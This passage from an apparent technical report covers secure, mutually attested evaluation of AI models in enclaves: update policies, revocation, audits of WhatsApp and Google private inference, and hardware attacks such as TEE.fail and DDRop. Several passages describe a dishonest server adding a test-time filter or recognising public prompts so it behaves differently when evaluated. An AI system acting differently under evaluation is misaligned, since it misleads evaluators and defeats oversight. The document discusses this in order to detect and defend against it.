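| Can the owner install a fix the same day? | No | Yes, if it holds K | Only if the evaluator signs that day |
| Can the owner install a server that copies prompts? | No | Yes, if it holds K | Only if the evaluator approves it by mistake |
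| Who can hold up a fix? | The rule blocks every fix until the agreement ends | The holder of K | Either party |
| What does the evaluator do for each update? | Negotiates a new agreement | Nothing | Rebuilds the program, reads the changes and signs |

The minimum version in the signer rule keeps out old releases but gives little protection against the key's holder, who chooses the version numbers and could label a malicious server version 100. Intel has added further product and configuration values that distinguish between one developer's enclaves, but Chen and Zhang question how much these help, because the developer has to manage them properly.

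The signer rule works better for chip firmware, which the parties can't build themselves. Trask and colleagues point out that every user of the hardware gets the same firmware, so an operator can't target one victim with a special version. But the owner of a model server could build a malicious version for a single evaluator. The parties can therefore accept firmware by signer and minimum version, list exact measurements for the programs they build themselves, and require signatures from both to change the list.

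### Keeping old versions out

A fix is useless if the host can still launch the old build. The signatures on policy version 1 stay valid after the parties sign version 2, so something has to keep a record that version 2 exists. A new enclave starts empty, so it has no such record.

*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes Keyfort, a system for small connected devices that solves this with a trusted layer beneath the enclaves. This layer stores the latest version number it has seen for each program and checks it before starting an enclave. In a cloud evaluation, each party can keep the record on its own computer. Whenever it signs policy version n, it sets

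n_min := max(n_min, n)

and from then on it refuses to upload anything to an enclave that carries an earlier policy. An automatic service that releases keys needs the same record, and its operators have to make sure that restoring a backup doesn't bring back an old n_min.

An expiry date helps if a party misses news of a flaw. With a 30-day limit, a forgotten policy can do harm for at most another 30 days. The parties have to enforce the limit themselves. Zheng and Arden suggest that enclaves could measure lifetimes with SGX's trusted timer, but they leave this to future work.

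Revocation deals with a program that becomes unacceptable before its policy expires. Zheng and Arden's Decent platform includes a design for "revokers", enclaves that keep lists of banned program hashes. Every component fetches the list periodically and shuts down if the revoker doesn't respond, because a host could otherwise hide a revocation by blocking the message. The prototype doesn't yet support revokers.

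Zheng and Arden suggest that a revoker could act once it has received a set number of requests. For two parties, that number should be one, because otherwise the owner could keep a leaky server on the list by withholding its request. Letting one party trigger a revocation gives neither any new power before a run, since either can already refuse to upload. But during a run, an owner that expected a bad score could revoke its own server to avoid it. The parties should therefore agree beforehand which flaws justify stopping a run.

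Nobody can revoke a revoker in Decent, partly because two revokers could otherwise ban each other, and it would be unclear which decision should count.

### Raising a firmware minimum

When a chip maker fixes its firmware, the host has to install the fix. On a rented machine the host is the cloud provider, so the owner and the evaluator can only wait. If they raise the policy's minimum firmware version too early, there may be no available machine that passes. If they keep running in the meantime, their secrets depend on flawed firmware. They can avoid both problems by pausing runs that use secrets until attestation reports show the fixed version as committed, then signing a policy with the higher minimum.

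SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains that many developers have been less strict because firmware updates are cumbersome for most PC users, so letting software run on out-of-date machines is sometimes more practical. A company that sells a film player to the public may have to accept this, but two parties planning an evaluation can wait or rent a different machine.

A minimum firmware version also depends on the chip reporting its version correctly, which AMD's version-specific signing keys are meant to guarantee. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed from which these keys are derived. An attacker with the seed could forge reports for any later firmware. Raising the minimum wouldn't help, so the parties would have to exclude the affected chips from the policy.

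### Update rules in deployed services

Confidential Space, the Google operating system image that the 2026 pilot used, has support labels that a party can check to deny its data to outdated images, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*. The newest image is labeled LATEST for about a month. A STABLE image is one that Google still supports and monitors for vulnerabilities. Google Cloud advises against requiring LATEST for long-running jobs, because a newer image may come out during the job. The running image would then lose the LATEST label and fail the check, even though its software hadn't changed.

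Requiring only the STABLE label is similar to a signer rule, because Google decides which releases are acceptable. This is convenient, but an evaluator of a Google model would be leaving that decision to the model's owner. The evaluator could instead require both an exact measurement and the label. Google could then withdraw the image from use but couldn't substitute another.

Checking the label also keeps out debug images, which don't have one. NCC Group (2025), a security company, warned that a policy without this check might let a program on a debug image reach data in Amazon's cloud. A careful policy would include both this check and the direct test, listed in Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, that debugging has been off since the machine started.

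Pinning an image can also delay improvements. According to Google Cloud's release notes (2026), an image published on May 20 added support for Intel's attestation service as an independent verifier. If its policy pinned an earlier image, an evaluator that wanted to rely less on Google would have needed a new policy to use Intel's service.

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, whose members vote on changes, has a procedure for replacing software without stopping the service. Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* gives an example with three machines:

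1. The members approve the new code's measurement.
2. The operators add three machines running the new code, and the members vote to trust them. The service now has six machines.
3. The three old machines retire one by one. The service can't record changes for a few seconds whenever a new machine takes the lead.
4. The members remove the old version from the approved list.

On AMD hardware, a new container can change only the policy digest in the HOST_DATA field and not the launch measurement, so Microsoft has a separate proposal for approving that digest. The framework can also run JavaScript applications, which members can replace without the upgrade procedure. An evaluator that checked only the measurement of such a service might not detect the replacement.

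The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) recommends a similar overlap for large services. Verifiers should accept the new version before anyone deploys it, accept both during the rollout, and then stop accepting the old one, or the new one if it fails. Without the overlap, machines still waiting for the update would fail attestation and the service might go down.

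As long as verifiers accept both versions, a host can choose the flawed one. A service with many users may need to take that risk, but two parties can usually stop using version 1, wait a few days, and start again with version 2.

### Why one enclave per job makes updates easier

When a long-running service is patched, the new version needs the data that the old one saved. An SGX enclave can encrypt this data with a key that only programs with the same measurement can derive, but then the patched version can't read it. Alternatively, the enclave can use a key available to every enclave from the same developer on that machine. The patched version can then read the data, but so can any malicious program the developer signs. The parties must therefore choose between exact hashes and trusted signers for stored data too.

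The host could also give the new program an old copy of the saved data. Keyfort detects this by storing a counter with the data and comparing it with a second counter that the trusted layer keeps.

If a key service has already given a version 1 enclave the key to the model weights, refusing version 1 later doesn't take the key back. Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* recommends changing the key that encrypts a service's records, for example when machines leave the service, to limit the damage from a leak. But the new key protects only later records. The model's owner can also re-encrypt its weights under a new key, but this won't help if an attacker already has the old key and a copy of the old encrypted file.

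When each job runs in its own short-lived enclave, no state carries over to the next job, so a new policy can take effect then. Trask and colleagues shut their enclave down after the evaluation. In the prototype built by Thijsman and colleagues, changing the agreed manifest requires a full reset. The code, data and results exist only in memory, so they disappear when the machine shuts down.

The owner has to load its weights again each time. At 10 gigabits per second, loading a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes, which is short compared with an evaluation that runs for hours.

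A job already in progress keeps its old software. Raising the minimum version doesn't affect an enclave that has already passed its checks. Revocation works only if the enclave checks for it. The parties therefore have to decide whether to let the job finish. If the flaw lets the host read the enclave's memory, they should stop the job immediately, although this won't recover anything that has already leaked.

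### What a patch costs in each design

If the owner patches its model server and the evaluator's grader stays the same, MAGE still changes the measurements of both programs, because the server's new hash state changes the shared table. In the earlier two-digit example, the server's code was 20 and the grader's was 95. If a patch changes the server's code to 21, their sum rises from 115 to 116. The grader's measurement is now the last two digits of 95 + 3 × 116 = 443, so it changes from 40 to 43. The evaluator has to insert the new table, sign the grader again and redeploy it.

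Chen and Zhang deliberately left out support for updates. A new version may behave differently, so they want everyone to inspect it before trusting the group again. They compare this to blockchain programs, which are also hard to patch after release.

Imamura's current tools likewise regenerate every program after any change, but Imamura proves that regenerating only the affected programs would work. These are the patched program and any program that refers to its source, directly or through a chain of references.

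For example, suppose the model server and the grader refer to each other. The server also refers to a safety filter, and a dashboard that displays scores refers to the grader. The effects of a patch would be:

- **Dashboard:** only the dashboard needs rebuilding.
- **Model server or grader:** the server, the grader and the dashboard need rebuilding, but the filter doesn't.
- **Safety filter:** all four need rebuilding.

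The method first builds the programs that don't depend on any others, here the filter, and writes their measurements directly into the programs that refer to them. It needs the recursion theorem only for programs that refer to each other in a loop. If the only programs are a server and a grader that check each other, they form such a loop, so both still need the theorem.

In Decent, the grader's program and measurement stay the same, but every component must restart with a new list. To avoid the restart, Zheng and Arden allow the original list to name a "verifier" enclave, which can approve new programs later, for example after collecting signed approvals from the people whose data is at stake. If the verifier required both parties' signatures, it would apply the joint rule without a restart.

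| Design | Does the grader's measurement change? | What the evaluator does to its grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGE | Yes | Inserts the new table, signs and redeploys |
| Recursion theorem | Yes | Regenerates, rebuilds and redeploys |
| Common image | Yes | Deploys the new shared image |
| Decent, without a verifier | No | Restarts it with the new list |
| Jointly signed policy | No | Relaunches it with the new policy |
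| Auditors' signed list | No | Relaunches it with the new list |
| Measurement notary | No | Nothing |

These differences matter less if every job starts new enclaves anyway. In each design, somebody still has to review the patched server, which probably takes longer than the rebuild. After the 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, not computing overhead.

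### A GPU driver flaw, day by day

In May 2026 NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its GPU drivers. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*, the worst was rated 8.8 out of 10 and could let an attacker run code, gain extra privileges or steal data. On May 18, OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) alerted research-computing sites and listed three affected series of Linux drivers.

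Suppose an owner and an evaluator were using one of those drivers in the owner's compartment. A sandbox there stops the model program from sending prompts anywhere except to the grader. A program that gained extra privileges through the driver might escape the sandbox, so the evaluator has good reason to want the fix. The flaw and the notice are real, but the rest of this timeline is invented:

| Date | What happens | Policy in force |
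| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1 | Both parties sign version 1, which lists the server's measurement, m_A1, and the grader's, m_B. It expires on July 31. | Version 1 |
| May 18 | The parties learn of the flaw. The evaluator suspends version 1. | None |
| May 20 | The owner sends the patched image's source, its measurement, m_A2, a list of changes and a draft of version 2. | None |
| May 22 | The evaluator rebuilds the image, gets m_A2, confirms that only the driver has changed, and signs. | None |
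| May 23 | The owner signs, and both parties set n_min to 2. | Version 2 |
| May 24 | The host launches the old server with version 1. Both parties refuse to upload. | Version 2 |

On May 24, the server's attestation report contains the digest of version 1, while both parties expect the digest of version 2. If the host tried the old server with the new policy, the digest would match, but the measurement would be m_A1, which version 2 doesn't list. Both attempts fail before any weights or prompts leave their owners.

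The evaluator can finish its review in two days because so little has changed. It only has to confirm that the new driver's files match NVIDIA's release, not judge every line. The parties could save those two days by measuring the driver separately and accepting any NVIDIA-signed version above an agreed minimum. They already trust NVIDIA for the GPU, so this would add little risk.

### When the evaluator delays

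Suppose the only engineer who can rebuild the image for the evaluator is away until June 15. No evaluation can run for four weeks. The prompts and weights are safe, but the owner may miss its promised date for publishing a score. An evaluator could also delay on purpose to get better access to the model. The owner can postpone its announcement or find another evaluator, but it can't approve the patch alone.

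A delay in signing the new policy is much more dangerous if version 1 stays in force, because the flawed server would keep receiving prompts while its replacement waited. Either party alone should therefore be able to suspend a policy, even though a new one needs both signatures.

The parties could set a deadline for reviewing security fixes, but they have to decide what happens if it passes without a decision. If silence counts as approval, a dishonest owner can get a malicious server approved by submitting it just before a holiday. Letting the agreement lapse is safer, because nothing runs without approval and the owner knows when to look for another evaluator. The evaluator can reduce the risk of delay by naming a second reviewer, or by reading the changes while an outside group does the rebuild.

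A signer rule would have let the owner install the fix on May 20, but the owner could have installed any other change just as quickly.

### When the patch changes the answers

Suppose the image that the owner sends on May 20 also contains a new inference engine, the software that runs the model. The change could be innocent, since NVIDIA's updates also covered two of its programs for serving models, Triton Inference Server and TensorRT-LLM, according to OSG's notice. Even so, a new engine may round numbers differently, which can change some answers. A dishonest owner could also use a patch to add a filter that blocks harmful answers during the test.

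The hash of the weights would be the same in either case, but the way a model runs can affect its score. Schnabl and colleagues, for example, tested a compressed model that did worse than an uncompressed version. If a server compressed the weights after checking their hash, the check would still pass but the score could fall.

An evaluator with access to the source can find such changes by comparing the two versions and ask the owner to put only the security fix in version 2, leaving the other changes for version 3. If the inference code is secret, the evaluator sees only that the measurement has changed, as expected after a patch.

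It can still run the same prompts on both images. The old image has a known flaw, so these should be public or retired prompts. Suppose that 1,000 prompts produce 30 harmful answers before the patch and 21 after it. Eighteen prompts produce harmful answers both times, 12 do so only before the patch, and 3 only after it. If the patch had no effect, each of the 15 prompts with different results would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would be

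2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2^15 ≈ 3.5%

The patch therefore probably made the server's answers safer, and the evaluator shouldn't report the lower rate as an improvement in the model.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a dishonest server could recognise the public prompts and behave as before. The evaluator can compare models fairly by rerunning its secret test for all of them on the patched software. Otherwise it should report the scores from before and after the patch as separate series, each with the digest of the policy in force.

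## How far a matching measurement can be trusted

An enclave can pass every check in the launch policy and still leak the prompts or the weights. It may load a setting that nobody measured, or the software that checks its report may have a bug. If somebody has compromised the chip, the measurement may be forged. A better policy prevents some of these failures, while others depend on who has access to the machine and how much data the parties put into it.

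### Settings outside the measurement

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. To offer AI features such as message summaries, Meta processes the text in enclaves that use AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026, describes an audit that found 28 issues before the launch, eight of them of high severity. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.)

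The enclave loaded settings files after the chip had taken the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting that made the system load extra code at start-up, such as code that sent every message to a secret server. Users' phones would still have accepted the attestation report, because the measured code hadn't changed.

Meta now limits the characters a setting can contain and rejects settings known to be dangerous, but this filter can miss a dangerous setting that nobody thought of. An owner and an evaluator need only one configuration for one job, so they can use a stricter policy that contains a hash of the complete settings file. The measured program refuses to start with any other file.

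Three more of the problems would each need a clause:

| What Trail of Bits found | Meta's fix | Clause for an evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The host supplied unmeasured tables describing the machine's hardware. False entries could give a fake device access to protected memory. | A custom bootloader verifies the tables, and tampering changes the measurement. | The measurement covers the hardware tables, or measured code checks them. |
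| The client believed the firmware version stated in the report. Compromised old firmware could claim to be newer. | The client reads the version from AMD's signed certificate. | The firmware minimum applies to the version in the chip maker's certificate. |
| Reports contained no fresh value. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could reuse its report indefinitely. | Each report includes a random value from the user's connection. | Each party supplies a nonce, and the report also covers the session keys. |

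The last fix prevents replay attacks but not relay attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists WhatsApp's service among the systems affected by weaknesses in attested connections.

Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight unfixed, all low-severity or informational, and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits regards the problems as implementation mistakes rather than fundamental flaws in enclaves, but expects other deployments to repeat them.

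Negative testing (giving a system bad inputs and confirming that it rejects them) could have caught many of these mistakes. The policy could require a rehearsal with a public model and made-up prompts, in which each side would try an altered settings file, an old attestation report and no report at all. Neither side would upload real secrets until the system had rejected all three.

### What an audit leaves out

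Google's Private AI Compute is a similar service, which lets phones use larger models on Google's servers. Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on a review of it, described in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025): 21 on the architecture, 64 on selected components, and 15 on the public report.

Of the review's eleven findings, three were medium risk, four low and four informational. Two of the medium-risk findings could let an attacker exhaust a program's memory. The third could let someone with access to Google's servers use timing to link a request to a user. Google said it was working on the findings.

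The reviews of Google's and WhatsApp's services covered different things, so Google's lower count of findings, 11 against 28, doesn't show that its service is safer. NCC Group's review of Google's service excluded the platform based on AMD SEV-SNP, the phone apps, and the implementation of the protocol that connects Google's internal servers. Several of the WhatsApp problems arose where the software meets the AMD SEV-SNP hardware.

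Some claims within the scope were also hard to check. The consultants couldn't feasibly confirm that user data never reached programs outside the review. They had no direct access, so they watched Google demonstrate over a shared screen that a crash didn't save a copy of a program's memory. It was unclear whether some programs loaded security-relevant settings that Google's transparency log didn't track, which would be a gap much like the one in WhatsApp's service. An evaluator that accepts an audit in place of its own review should therefore have the policy list the components and versions the auditor examined. Anything else in the trusted computing base still needs to be reviewed.

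Anderson and colleagues also describe weaknesses that would matter in an evaluation:

- **Missing reports.** A function in Google's session library reports success if it receives no successful attestation results at all. This shouldn't happen in normal use, but it is a good reason to include a missing report in the rehearsal.
- **Outgoing connections.** Google's lists of permitted connections don't reliably stop a malicious program, which can ignore them. The policy should require measured code outside the secret program to enforce such limits.
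- **Message lengths.** Encryption hides the text of a message but not its length. If a model's refusals are shorter than its other answers, a host that sees the encrypted answers could estimate how often the model refused. Padding every message to the same length prevents this.

The review concludes that Google's design gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose user data. A central Google service checks the enclaves' attestation reports, and the other servers rely on its result. If Google made this service approve a modified server, that server could copy the data elsewhere. Many phone users may accept this risk, but an evaluator testing Google's model wants to keep its prompts from Google as a whole, so it needs a clause that lets it verify the reports itself.

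### Attacks on the processor

Even perfect software depends on the chip to keep memory secret and report measurements accurately. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describe attacks that need both physical access to a server and control of its host software. *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* describe attacks on AMD processors that need only control of the host software.

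| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025 | Physical access, control of the host software, and equipment costing under $1,000 | Take attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and take signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| DDRop, disclosed in September 2026 | One brief visit, control of the host software, and $159 of parts | Read a protected virtual machine's memory on Intel TDX, and forge a launch measurement |
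| *Mior*, published in September 2026 | Control of the host software | Read and change protected memory on AMD SEV-SNP, and forge attestation reports |
| *SKYFALL* | Control of the host software | Recover data from AMD confidential virtual machines |

The forgeries are the most serious result for mutual attestation. With a stolen Intel key, an attacker can sign a report containing any measurement, even for an unprotected program. Chuang and colleagues also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran GPU jobs outside any enclave. In DDRop, the attacker launches a virtual machine with a back door and gives it the measurement of a trusted one. An evaluator's compartment would find the expected measurement, accept the peer and send it the prompts.

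The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading its data. The attack on another virtual machine's memory worked in TDX's default mode, but the optional stronger mode would block it. Forging the measurement works in both modes, so a clause requiring the stronger mode helps but isn't enough.

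AMD and Intel don't plan to fix the physical attacks on current processors. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP isn't meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and lists three affected families of server processor, including the Xeon 6. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change how these processors encrypt memory.

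Intel (2025) also advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, but an ordinary attestation report contains nothing about the building or the people in it.

In November 2026 AMD announced a version of its Versal chips designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, as TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports. But Versal is a separate product line from the EPYC server processors that run SEV-SNP.

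The launch policy can require minimum firmware versions to protect against software attacks that have a fix, and it can exclude chips for which no fix exists. Firmware requirements don't protect against someone who can open the server, so the policy also has to specify the machine and its location.

### When the host is one of the rivals

A machine's operator starts with both physical access to the server and control of its host software, a combination an outsider would have trouble getting. In ordinary cloud computing, the operator has little reason to use them against a customer. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, treat the data centre as a disinterested third party because it would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines.

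A model owner that hosts the evaluation may benefit from seeing the prompts, and it has weeks to prepare the machine. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud. The physical attacks show that a host may be able to break an enclave's guarantees alone, although Trask and colleagues write that the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to do so. There is no sign that Google tried, and its cloud business gives it a strong reason not to, but an owner that sold no cloud services would have less to lose.

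**Naming the machine.** An attacker could also steal an attestation key from a server in their own home and use it to impersonate a server in a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* prevents this by having an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it manages. The verifier checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation evidence, and the check took about 5 milliseconds in tests. A key stolen from another chip fails because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that chip's identifier. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a similar signed statement for Intel machines.

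Two parties using one known server can put its chip identifier in the launch policy. The identifier shows the evaluator which machine is running, and a certificate identifies who manages it, but neither shows that the manager is honest. If the owner is the host, the owner's certificate for its own chip does not protect the evaluator from the owner.

A third-party data centre with no stake in the score would keep both rivals away from the machine. Some risk would remain. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn about rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and authorities who compel access. The parties would also need to control who administers the host software. But an attacker would have to corrupt another organisation's staff or supply chain, which is harder than tampering with a machine in its own server room.

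The parties' engineers could open the server together, look for added devices, record the chip identifier and seal the case. One visit isn't enough, because someone could attack the server afterwards. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account that describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The policy should therefore require cameras or one guard from each side until the enclave shuts down. Inspectors might still miss a memory module that somebody had modified before delivery. To reduce that risk, the parties could buy several identical servers, pick one at random for the job, and take another apart.

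The evaluator can limit what enters the enclave by uploading only a random sample of its prompts. Suppose it uploads 500 of its 5,000 prompts, and about 3% of the answers are harmful. The margin of error on that rate is roughly 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the full set, but a leak would expose only a tenth of the test. If a later model does much better on the 500 than on a fresh sample from the rest, the evaluator has reason to suspect a leak.

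The owner can't do the same with its weights, because the model needs all of them to run. It can instead start with a less valuable model, as Google did with Flash-Lite, or host the job itself. Whichever party doesn't host bears most of the physical risk, because its prompts or weights are on the other party's hardware. If no neutral site is available, owner hosting with a small sample of prompts is probably the better choice, since writing new prompts costs much less than training a new model.

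### Trust in the chip maker

Anderson and colleagues point out that whoever designs and builds the hardware can always add a hidden channel to it. Guarding the building doesn't prevent this. Computing on encrypted data would avoid the problem, but they consider it impractical for AI inference for the foreseeable future.

Private AI Compute runs its models on chips that Google designs. An evaluator testing a Google model on that system would therefore depend on Google as model owner, host and chip maker. The 2026 pilot at least avoided relying on Google's chips, because it used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU.

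Even if every user gets the same firmware, as Trask and colleagues argue, the chip maker could still target one victim by certifying a key that belongs to no chip. Whoever held that key could sign reports for an enclave that didn't exist. Listing the chip identifier wouldn't help, since the maker could put the same identifier in the false certificate. Two companies can reasonably discount this risk, because being caught would badly damage the chip maker's business.

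Rival states can't easily dismiss the risk of a compromised chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and Hygon is Chinese. Each government could secretly pressure its own manufacturers, and might risk a scandal to obtain even one foreign model or test set. Letting each state choose the chip for its own compartment doesn't solve the problem. The evaluator's prompts still have to enter the compartment that holds the weights, so at least one state must trust a chip that the other may control. Buying chips at random on the open market makes it hard to tamper with a particular machine, but a back door in the design would be in every chip.

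The states could instead assume the chip cannot be trusted and stop data from leaving the room. They would run the evaluation in a guarded, shielded room in a third country, on a machine with no network connection. The only output would be a score on a screen that both delegations read. A whole-number score from 0 to 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry at most about 10 bits, little more than one character of text. Afterward, the delegations would destroy every part that could have stored data.

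This would be slow and expensive, and it would rely on the guards and shielding instead of the chip. A rigged chip could still produce a false score. Attestation would be a second layer of protection, useful mainly against people who could access the machine but not influence its maker.

### Running on several makers' hardware

The parties could try to avoid relying on one chip maker by repeating the evaluation on several makers' hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this so that people can later choose which attestation to trust. However, each extra enclave is another place where the secrets can leak.

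Suppose an attacker has a probability p of breaking any one maker's enclave during the evaluation, and that the n enclaves fail independently. An attacker who breaks an enclave can read its secrets and change its score. The parties accept a score only if all the enclaves agree, allowing for small rounding differences. Then

probability of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

probability of accepting a false score = p^n

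The first half of the table uses p = 5%, chosen only for illustration. Chips from different makers may fail together, since TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both Intel and AMD. The second half therefore assumes a 3% chance that one attack breaks every enclave and, if that doesn't happen, a separate 2% chance that each enclave is broken.

| Makers | Leak, independent failures | False score, independent failures | Leak, partly shared failures | False score, partly shared failures |
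| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% | 8.7% | 3.0% |

If failures are independent, using three makers nearly triples the chance of a leak but makes a false score extremely unlikely. If failures are partly shared, the chance of a false score only falls from 4.9% to 3.0%, and the chance of a leak still rises to 8.7%. The benefit shrinks further if all the machines use NVIDIA GPUs, since a flaw in those GPUs could affect every run.

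Running the test on several makers' hardware therefore suits an open-weight model and a public test, where nothing secret can leak and only the score needs protection. When the weights and prompts are secret, one enclave on hardware that both parties accept is usually safer. The evaluator could repeat the run on a second maker's hardware using only public prompts, which would put none of its secrets at further risk. But the owner would still have to expose its weights a second time, and matching scores on the public prompts wouldn't prove that the first machine had reported the secret test's score accurately.
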